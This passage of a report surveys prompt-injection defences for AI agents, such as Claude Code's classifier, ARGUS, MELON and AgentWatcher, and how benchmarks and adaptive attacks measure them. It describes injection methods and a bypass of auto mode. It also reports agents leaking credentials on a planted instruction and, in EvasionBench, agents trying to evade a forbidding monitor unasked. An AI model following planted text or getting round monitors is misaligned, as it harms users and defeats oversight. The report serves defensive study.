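The classifier, which now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. This probably helps the classifier understand what the user wants, but attackers could also exploit the file. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists CLAUDE.md files among the places where a planted instruction can persist between sessions.

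### Checks on work passed to sub-agents

When the main agent delegates a task, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the sub-agent's transcript. A classifier that received only this transcript would treat the whole task as authorised. If an injected instruction had already taken over the main agent, the classifier would mistake the attacker's request for the user's.

Claude Code therefore runs the classifier before the sub-agent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's own messages and stop the handover. The sub-agent's actions then go through the same checks as the main agent's. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work, because planted text may have taken it over while it was running. If the classifier flags something in this review, Claude Code still delivers the sub-agent's report to the main agent but adds a security warning at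 the top.

### Comparison with human approvers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic ran the classifier on the same commands.

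| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

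The testers had none of their own code or data to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study mostly tested whether people were paying attention. It provides little evidence on cases of unclear consent, where the classifier makes most of its known mistakes, and it didn't compare false alarms. The study is good evidence that the classifier is safer than a person who approves requests without paying much attention, but Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

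Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users choose their mode, so part of the gap may reflect different kinds of work.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier works better than constant human approval but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop a routine-looking setup step that installs malicious software. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test that found an 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks.

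Checking actions against the user's request also fails if an attacker deceives the user first. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to leak login details, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's instructions can't detect this attack, because the leak follows those instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would reliably stop such an attack.

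### A reviewer that receives tool output

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a second agent can review the request in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their output, and the proposed action. It doesn't receive Codex's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to gather missing information.

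This reviewer could check whether a job number came from a real query, or compare an account number with the invoice. But planted text can reach it too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injections involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections that deleted or altered data, the denial rate for injections fell to 90.2%. They think most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. The test sets differ from Anthropic's, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures which inputs work better.

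Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Auto-review reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but their average attack success rate without it was already 0.09%, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

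### Tracing the evidence behind an action

ARGUS, which Weng and colleagues published in May 2026 as a defence against context-aware injection, traces the evidence for an action before the agent carries it out.

ARGUS first extracts three constraints, called task invariants, from the user's request. For the bookkeeper, one might be that the assistant may pay only invoices that are due. ARGUS then builds a graph of what led to what. For example, her request leads to a mailbox search, which leads to an email.

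ARGUS uses a model called the context segmenter to divide each new text into benign and anomalous passages. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports. For instance, a bill may cite a compliance policy that the agent never looked up. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in the agent's context because deleting them removed useful information in early tests. However, it doesn't accept them as justification for an action that changes something.

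When the agent proposes such an action $a$, ARGUS traces each of its details back to the passages that support it. It releases the action if

$$\big(G(a) \lor E(a, S_b)\big) \land I(a).$$

$G(a)$ is true if every detail of the action $a$ traces back to benign passages. If not, $E(a, S_b)$ tests whether the benign passages $S_b$ would justify the action without the anomalous ones. $I(a)$ tests whether the action stays within the task invariants. If ARGUS blocks the action, it gives the agent a hint about what to verify before trying again.

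In the altered invoice, the amount comes from the supplier's original text, but the account number comes only from the notice about a new bank. If the segmenter marks that notice as anomalous, ARGUS blocks the payment and might suggest verifying the payee. It would do the same for a real change of bank until the agent found other evidence of the change. If the segmenter accepts the notice, ARGUS allows the payment, because paying the supplier is part of the task. ARGUS also can't catch a wholly forged invoice.

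On AgentLure, Weng and colleagues' benchmark, ARGUS reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 87.5% of tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it, a difference of only two tasks out of 40. Token use rose by 24%. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task 34.1% of the time with ARGUS and 38.4% without a defence, so blocking the harmful action didn't generally lead the agent to complete the task, despite the hints.

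Weng and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| Without the context segmenter | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| Without tracing details to passages | 7.5% | 85.0% |
| Without the test of benign evidence | 11.2% | 90.0% |
| Without the task invariants | 8.1% | 85.0% |

ARGUS loses most of its protection without the segmenter, so it still depends on a model's ability to spot suspicious text, although that model can use the history of the task. The segmenter also has to read whatever the attacker wrote. When people with full knowledge of ARGUS rewrote the attacks, the overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but the rate for attacks through messages between agents rose from 2.5% to 15%. All these tests used GPT-4o mini for both the agent and the defence.

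### Finding the influential text and applying written rules

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to keep the relevant outside text while avoiding the errors that long inputs cause. The detector first uses the attention weights of a small language model to look for the passages that most influenced the proposed action.

If $v_i$ is the average attention from the action to token $i$ of the outside text, each window of ten tokens gets the score

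$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} v_{i+k}.$$

AgentWatcher takes the window with the highest score, adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, and repeats this until it has three separate passages. Together they contain at most 630 tokens, however long the agent's history is.

A second model, the monitor, receives these passages with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of written rules. Some rules describe injections, such as requests for work beyond the task, and others describe exceptions, such as instructions the agent needs to follow to complete the task. The monitor gives a short explanation and quotes any planted instruction it finds, so a developer can check its reasoning and change the rules.

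With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of two attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while task completion without attacks fell only from 73% to 71%. The monitor did almost as well when it received all the outside text, so selecting passages added little on this benchmark. Selection helped more in some tests with longer texts. On a set of programming tasks, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with selected passages and 10% with the full text.

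AgentDyn is a harder test of false alarms because every task in it depends on a helpful outside instruction. AgentWatcher stopped every attack there, and GPT-4o still completed 48.3% of the tasks, compared with 53% without a defence in Li and colleagues' test. But Wang and colleagues added a rule, for AgentDyn alone, that the mere presence of personal details isn't an injection. A company could adapt the rules to its own work in the same way, but would probably see more errors until it did.

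Each check took 8.2 seconds on average, so checking 200 tool calls one after another would take about 27 minutes. Wang and colleagues recommend checking only high-risk actions.

One of the exceptions would cause trouble with the altered invoice because it treats text as benign if it comes from the source named in the user's task. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay a supplier's bill, the monitor could treat a notice sent from the supplier's hacked mailbox as benign. Under another rule, the monitor must flag malicious attempts to control funds, so it would have to determine which rule applies.

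AgentWatcher relies only partly on actions. It uses the agent's action to choose which text to inspect, but its monitor then looks for planted instructions in that text and must flag them even if the agent ignored them.

### Repeating the step without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on tool output and hardly at all on the user's request. If $q$ is the request, $O$ the tool output and $a$ the next action, they expect that under a successful attack

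$$P(a \mid q, O) \approx P(a \mid O).$$

MELON therefore runs each step twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the tool output and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs produce similar calls to the same tool, MELON stops the agent before it executes the call. MELON also stores calls from earlier neutral runs, because the agent may finish part of the user's task before it starts the attacker's.

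With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 51.03% to 0.95%. It also lowered task completion without attacks from 80.41% to 68.04% and roughly doubled the cost of model calls. MELON wrongly flagged nine of 97 harmless tasks (9.28%), all of which told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, but many people want agents for such tasks. The bookkeeper's request to pay what is due is similar. Because the invoices contain requests for payment, the agent might make the same payment request in the neutral run as in the real one, and MELON would then flag it.

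Weng and colleagues' test on AgentLure supports this concern. MELON let only 1.6% of attacks succeed, fewer than ARGUS, but it blocked at least one action in 35% of the harmless tasks, compared with 7.5% for ARGUS.

Checks on tool calls can miss attacks that work through the agent's written answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that succeeded against MELON and found that 73% achieved their goal this way, for instance by getting the agent to recommend an expensive purchase. These attacks needed no tool call, so MELON had nothing to compare.

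### Reading the agent's reasoning

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safety tools that Meta released in April 2025. It inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked the agent's goal, according to The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025). Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes these signs as divergence from the developer's policy or the user's goal.

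*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, according to The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025). Adding Prompt-Guard-2 reduced attack success to 1.75%, but task completion fell to 42.7%.

An agent's reasoning can reveal a change of goal before the agent does anything harmful, and it might have exposed some of the attacks that MELON missed. But an agent that has accepted a planted instruction may give a convincing justification for following it. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't show its classifier the agent's prose, but it regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a useful separate check.

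### What a detector should be shown

| Detector | Evidence it receives | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's transcript classifier | User's messages and tool calls | Neither the agent's prose nor tool output can persuade it | It can't tell where a detail came from |
| Auto-review | Messages, visible updates, tool calls and relevant tool output | It can check the facts behind a request | Planted text can reach it |
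| ARGUS | User's request, outside text and the links between them | Outside text may legitimately supply details | It depends on labelling passages correctly |
| AgentWatcher | Task, action and the most influential passages | Short inputs are easier to judge | It may select the wrong passages or excuse a hacked source |
| MELON | Tool calls from runs with and without the request | A hijacked agent depends less on the request | It flags tasks that delegate decisions to outside text |
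| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning and the user's goal | Reasoning may reveal a change of goal | The reasoning may be misleading |

How much information a checker needs depends on the action. Deleting a database or sending secrets to a stranger is dangerous enough that the checker can usually judge it from the user's messages and the tool call alone. If a payment's details come from an email, the checker also needs evidence about those details.

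A developer can provide some of that evidence without passing on the attacker's words. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself first checks for such work and gives the classifier the result. After the safety company Apollo Research found successful attacks, Anthropic also gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. In Apollo's tests, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Ordinary code could also check the invoice's account number against the company's supplier list and give the detector only the result.

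### Limiting what outside text can influence

CaMeL, proposed in 2025, is designed to limit what outside text can influence, so it doesn't depend on a detector recognising each bad action. A model plans the task from the user's request without reading any outside text, and the system then enforces fixed policies on where data may go. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent can send an email only to recipients who come from the user. If the bookkeeper asked for a summary, an instruction in a supplier's email couldn't add a payment to the plan. It could still change the summary's content, since such policies don't stop attacks that leave the flow of data unchanged, as Wang and colleagues point out. CaMeL's design reduces usefulness most on open-ended tasks, because a planner that hasn't read Alice's email can't plan to do what she asks in it. Developers also have to write policies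 that suit each application, and a policy that is too strict blocks legitimate work, just as a false alarm does.

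## How detection is measured, and what changes when attackers adapt

Most results for ARGUS, MELON, CaMeL and other prompt injection defences come from benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks and attacks that researchers use to compare defences. Most benchmarks use fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and change the attack. Benchmarks also contain a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic does, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use.

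### What the benchmarks measure

InjecAgent, from 2024, gives a model prepared tool output containing a planted instruction and records whether the model follows it. It tests a single step and doesn't measure whether the agent can still do useful work. AgentDojo, also from 2024, lets the agent carry out whole tasks in a simulated mailbox, bank or workplace chat. Researchers using it usually report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed. The first two show whether a defence stops attacks by making the agent useless.

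The user is honest in these benchmarks, so a good score on AgentDojo is little evidence that a detector handles jailbreaks well. AgentHarm covers malicious users. *StepGuard* (2026) describes it as a set of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, that an agent should refuse.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought the older benchmarks had become too simple. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan looks safe at little cost. The averages per task show how much the benchmarks differ:

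| Benchmark | Tools available | Steps | Applications involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

AgentDyn also puts planted text in more realistic places. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker's instruction is in the main text of a person's own website, so a detector can't determine whether the owner wrote it. AgentDyn puts such instructions in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy.

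CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading any outside text, stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in outside data, 1.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues concede that AgentDyn's attacks are weak against the newest models, so the benchmark is a better test of how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness than of security.

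Newer benchmarks cover more models and more specialised work. *INFUSE* (2026) reports 41,824 attack runs on 19 models, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. More capable models weren't necessarily more robust, and classifiers designed for chat safety did poorly on planted instructions. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether agents that manage computer networks avoid running a tool when its only authorisation appears in untrusted text. The payments assistant has to show the same restraint when someone asks for money by email.

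### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A faulty benchmark can produce a believable score, much as conversation length inflated the scores in Ozmen and Majumdar's test. Shaw (2026) audited the software behind one injection benchmark in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. The software planted an instruction only if a description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of 43 attacks, the description didn't match, so the agent never received the instruction, but the software still counted these runs as attacks.

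It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. If the payments assistant correctly paid a supplier and ignored a planted request to pay a stranger, this rule would still record a successful attack, because both payments use the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. One small model with an earlier rate of 62.8% scored 0% in the corrected test. It had read the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks but never followed it.

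The scoring error made agents look more vulnerable than they were. Undelivered attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an agent can't follow an instruction it never receives. Shaw's corrected software won't start a test if the planted text is somewhere the agent won't read. It also keeps a full record of each run so other researchers can check the scoring.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

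Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, reran the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn with an adaptive attacker. A language model revised each planted instruction over six rounds, guided by how often earlier versions had worked. It had no access to the agent's internals and didn't know which defence was running. With GPT-4o mini as the agent on AgentDojo, the attack success rates were:

| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
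|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The fixed test also ranked the defences wrongly. PIGuard scored best against the standard attack but was one of the weaker detectors against adaptive attacks, letting through almost twice as many as ProtectAI.

A low success rate for the standard attack may have little to do with the defence. The attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to this model would have looked excellent. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the best-known attack templates. Similarly, Shaw found that GPT-5.6 Terra followed only one of 43 planted instructions without a defence. Adding a second model to review its tool calls could therefore improve security very little, yet 11.5% of harmless tasks failed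 with the reviewer in place.

An attack's success also depends on how much of the task the user leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details. In the second, the user names the action but the details come from outside text, as when the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay what is due. In the third, outside text determines the action itself, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time in the first group and 54.2% in the third. When the user sends the agent to a document for its tasks, planted instructions can look like ordinary content, so a filter that searches for instructions has little to detect.

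Defences that limit the agent's actions held up better. DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, Progent restricts which tools it may call, and ROPE accepts sensitive details only if they can be traced to the user. Against these three, neither kind of attack succeeded more than 11% of the time in any group. On AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced GPT-4o mini's task completion by 18 percentage points, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7. But when Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, completion fell from 53% to 30% with DRIFT and to 7% with Progent. The evidence for robust protection with little loss of task completion therefore comes mostly from simple tasks.

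Even results for the same detector on the same benchmark can differ. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard reduced task completion on AgentDojo by a quarter to a half, depending on the model, while Wang and colleagues measured a drop only from 73% to 71%. The studies probably applied the detector differently, for example in how much text it read at once and what happened after it flagged something. A benchmark score depends on the whole set-up, so a company that installs the detector differently may get different results.

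*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve published defences it tested. Ma and colleagues regard this as a valuable worst case, because the attackers knew exactly how each defence worked and often had human help. Few criminals would start with that much knowledge. AutoDojo's attacker knew much less but still found weaknesses in most of the defences that had stopped the standard attack.

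An adaptive attack that fails doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents against injection, tried to test this method with an attacker that learns from its own successful attacks. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. These runs could have been reported as a perfect score, but the paper left them out of its results and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks.

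### Rare attacks and repeated checks

Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million sessions, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are real would be

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%.$$

Reviewers would have to read more than 100 alerts to find one attack. In a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the same detector would have 99% precision. For the reviewers, catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks to only 0.99%, while reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

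Agents add another problem, because a detector may check every action in a long session. If each check has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{100}\approx 33\%.$$

Claude Code's two-stage classifier had this false-positive rate in Anthropic's test. It would probably interrupt fewer harmless sessions of that length than the one-third this rate suggests, because false alarms tend to cluster in unusual projects.

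The same formula applies to attackers who try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 18\%.$$

An attacker can send 200 emails at almost no cost, so a success rate that looks negligible for one attempt may be unacceptable for a company with a public email address. But estimating the risk over many attempts from the single-attempt rate may be very inaccurate, because real attempts are seldom independent.

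### Repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 and since superseded, against an adaptive attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The model's system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, gives the attacker's success rates after one attempt and after 200. The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column shows what the formula would predict from the one-attempt rate.

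| Model and setting | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% | about 45% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded less often than we would expect if the attempts were independent, most likely because some goals are much harder than others. If an attack worked 90% of the time for a fifth of the goals and never for the rest, one attempt would succeed 18% of the time on average, but 200 attempts would achieve only a fifth of the goals. Learning from failures raises an attacker's success rate, but the differences between goals apparently mattered more in these tests.

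The formula therefore can't replace a measurement. A company needs to know the success rate after many attempts as well as after one, and ideally which goals the attacker achieved, because an average could hide one kind of theft that nearly always works.

The tests were also small. Every attack success rate after 200 attempts in the graphical interface is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests that the attacker had only 14 goals and achieved 11 of them without safeguards. The coding results are consistent with 40 goals. An attacker who could achieve as many as 7% of similar goals could still plausibly fail at all 40.

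The zero may also reflect a weak attacker. An earlier version of Gray Swan's attacker scored 0% against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. The stronger version scored 78.6% against the same model. A stronger attacker might also find weaknesses in the coding setting. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test scenarios were simple and the model always came across the planted text.

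### Newer models and other developers

Later Claude models did much better in these tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Mythos Preview's system card, reports that a single attempt against that model in the graphical interface succeeded 0.43% of the time. In a browser test, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 1 of 148 environments without safeguards, compared with 80.41% of environments for Opus 4.6. Yet Opus 4.6's own card had reported successful attacks in under 3% of browser scenarios. The model hadn't changed, so the new test must have been much harder. Comparing the figures in each model's own card would therefore greatly underestimate the improvement.

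Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 9.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external injection benchmark.

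Results reported under the same benchmark name aren't always comparable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. The Opus 4.6 system card put the rate for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark at 16.5%. By then Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped including attacks by users. The settings may also have differed.

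Other developers publish less comparable figures. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that the cards for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 didn't break down success rates by setting or number of attempts. It later found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 used an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and outside services, while Google split its safety information between a model card and a separate report. Meta had no card of this kind for its open Llama models. A buyer can't rank these companies' models from the companies' documents, because each developer chose its own test.

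A fairer comparison would put all the models through the same test. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates variables by changing one factor at a time, so that any difference in the results has a clear cause. This is difficult with adaptive attacks because an attacker who adapts to each model ends up using different attacks on each. Researchers can solve this problem by giving the attacker the same starting material, feedback and number of attempts for every model.

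### What a score of zero means

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past Claude Code's auto mode. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had found an attack success rate of 0.00% against that mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that the two results are compatible, because Rehberger's attack wasn't among the test's 72 scenarios.

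Running each scenario ten times shows whether its result is stable but adds little information about other scenarios, so the effective sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. If those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 4%. But attackers look for an attack that works and keep using it, so a 4% rate across all possible attacks could still mean a very high rate for the one they settle on.

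Rehberger ran each version of the attack only five times, so his success rate of 60–80% is uncertain. Even a few successes show that the detector can fail, but they don't show how often ordinary users will face such an attack. The commissioned test is better evidence about known attacks that many people copy, while Rehberger's result is better evidence about a skilled person with time to study the product.

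Anthropic responded that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is isolation from the operating system and control of network traffic. Rehberger considers this a mixed message because Anthropic had publicised the 0.00% figure. He has a point, since readers could easily take the figure for a property of the product, although it was accurate only for the 72 scenarios.

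### Many attacks, few techniques

A larger test set helps only if the attacks differ. Suppose a test contains 1,000 attacks, with 50 rewordings of each of 20 techniques, and the detector either catches or misses all the rewordings of a technique. The test then provides only 20 independent pieces of evidence. If the detector misses one technique, its recall is 95%, but an attacker who uses that technique will get through every time.

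Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports on a November study that found this problem in training data. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had encountered.

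The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other copy. A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three set-ups. Simple attacks had already beaten the original model on all 40 tasks, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

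The researchers think the attack tools kept rewording a few techniques that worked. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The team's own system, PIPETTE, instead rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their injections for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. When not under attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

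Duplicates can distort a detector's score in the same way. For example, a detector could score well on the planted instructions from Khodayari and colleagues' web scan by recognising a few dozen templates. A developer could get a more useful result by grouping attacks by technique, keeping whole groups out of the training data, and reporting recall for each group.

### Layers and isolation

Developers who accept that every detector will sometimes fail usually argue for several layers of defence. If one detector misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, and their errors are independent, only 2% of attacks get past both. But if the first detector also misses every attack that the second misses, 10% get through, and the first adds nothing. Two detectors trained on the same attacks may well miss many of the same ones.

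Layered defenses still make attacks harder. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%. They cut the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter, so they help more against an attacker who can make only a few attempts.

A developer may also accept slightly weaker protection in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the browser test for Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old safeguards and three (0.77%) with the new ones, but the new safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms on live traffic. That looks like a good trade, since constant false alarms may lead users to turn the protection off.

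Isolation limits the damage after every detector has failed. A developer can run an agent in a sandbox or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) and restrict the addresses it can contact. If the company's passwords never enter that environment, planted text can't make the agent reveal them. Isolation can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it.

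The same limits apply when the user is honest and all the outside text is harmless, because the agent itself may try to get around the monitor. EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark described in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives agents tasks that require an operation that a monitor forbids. With three attempts per task, some agents tried to get around the monitor in up to 98% of tasks and succeeded in up to 88%, although nobody had asked them to.

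Isolation also has weaknesses. A third party showed Anthropic that planted text could make Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, send out a user's files through a permitted address. Anthropic then restricted what the agent could send there. Running Cowork in a virtual machine also hid its activity from companies' security software, so administrators had to rely on exported logs. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out that useful agents need outside information, so some system still has to screen what passes in and out of the sandbox.

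Layers of defense can also interfere with each other. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. A classifier can flag such a command as destructive if it has no information about why the agent issued it. A company therefore needs a way to shut down a compromised agent from outside, without relying on the agent to stop the attack.

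For the payments assistant, the bookkeeper's company could let the tool prepare payments but not send them, restrict it to accounts on the supplier list, and set a daily limit. An altered invoice might still fool every detector, but the assistant couldn't pay the attacker's account unless someone had added it to the list.
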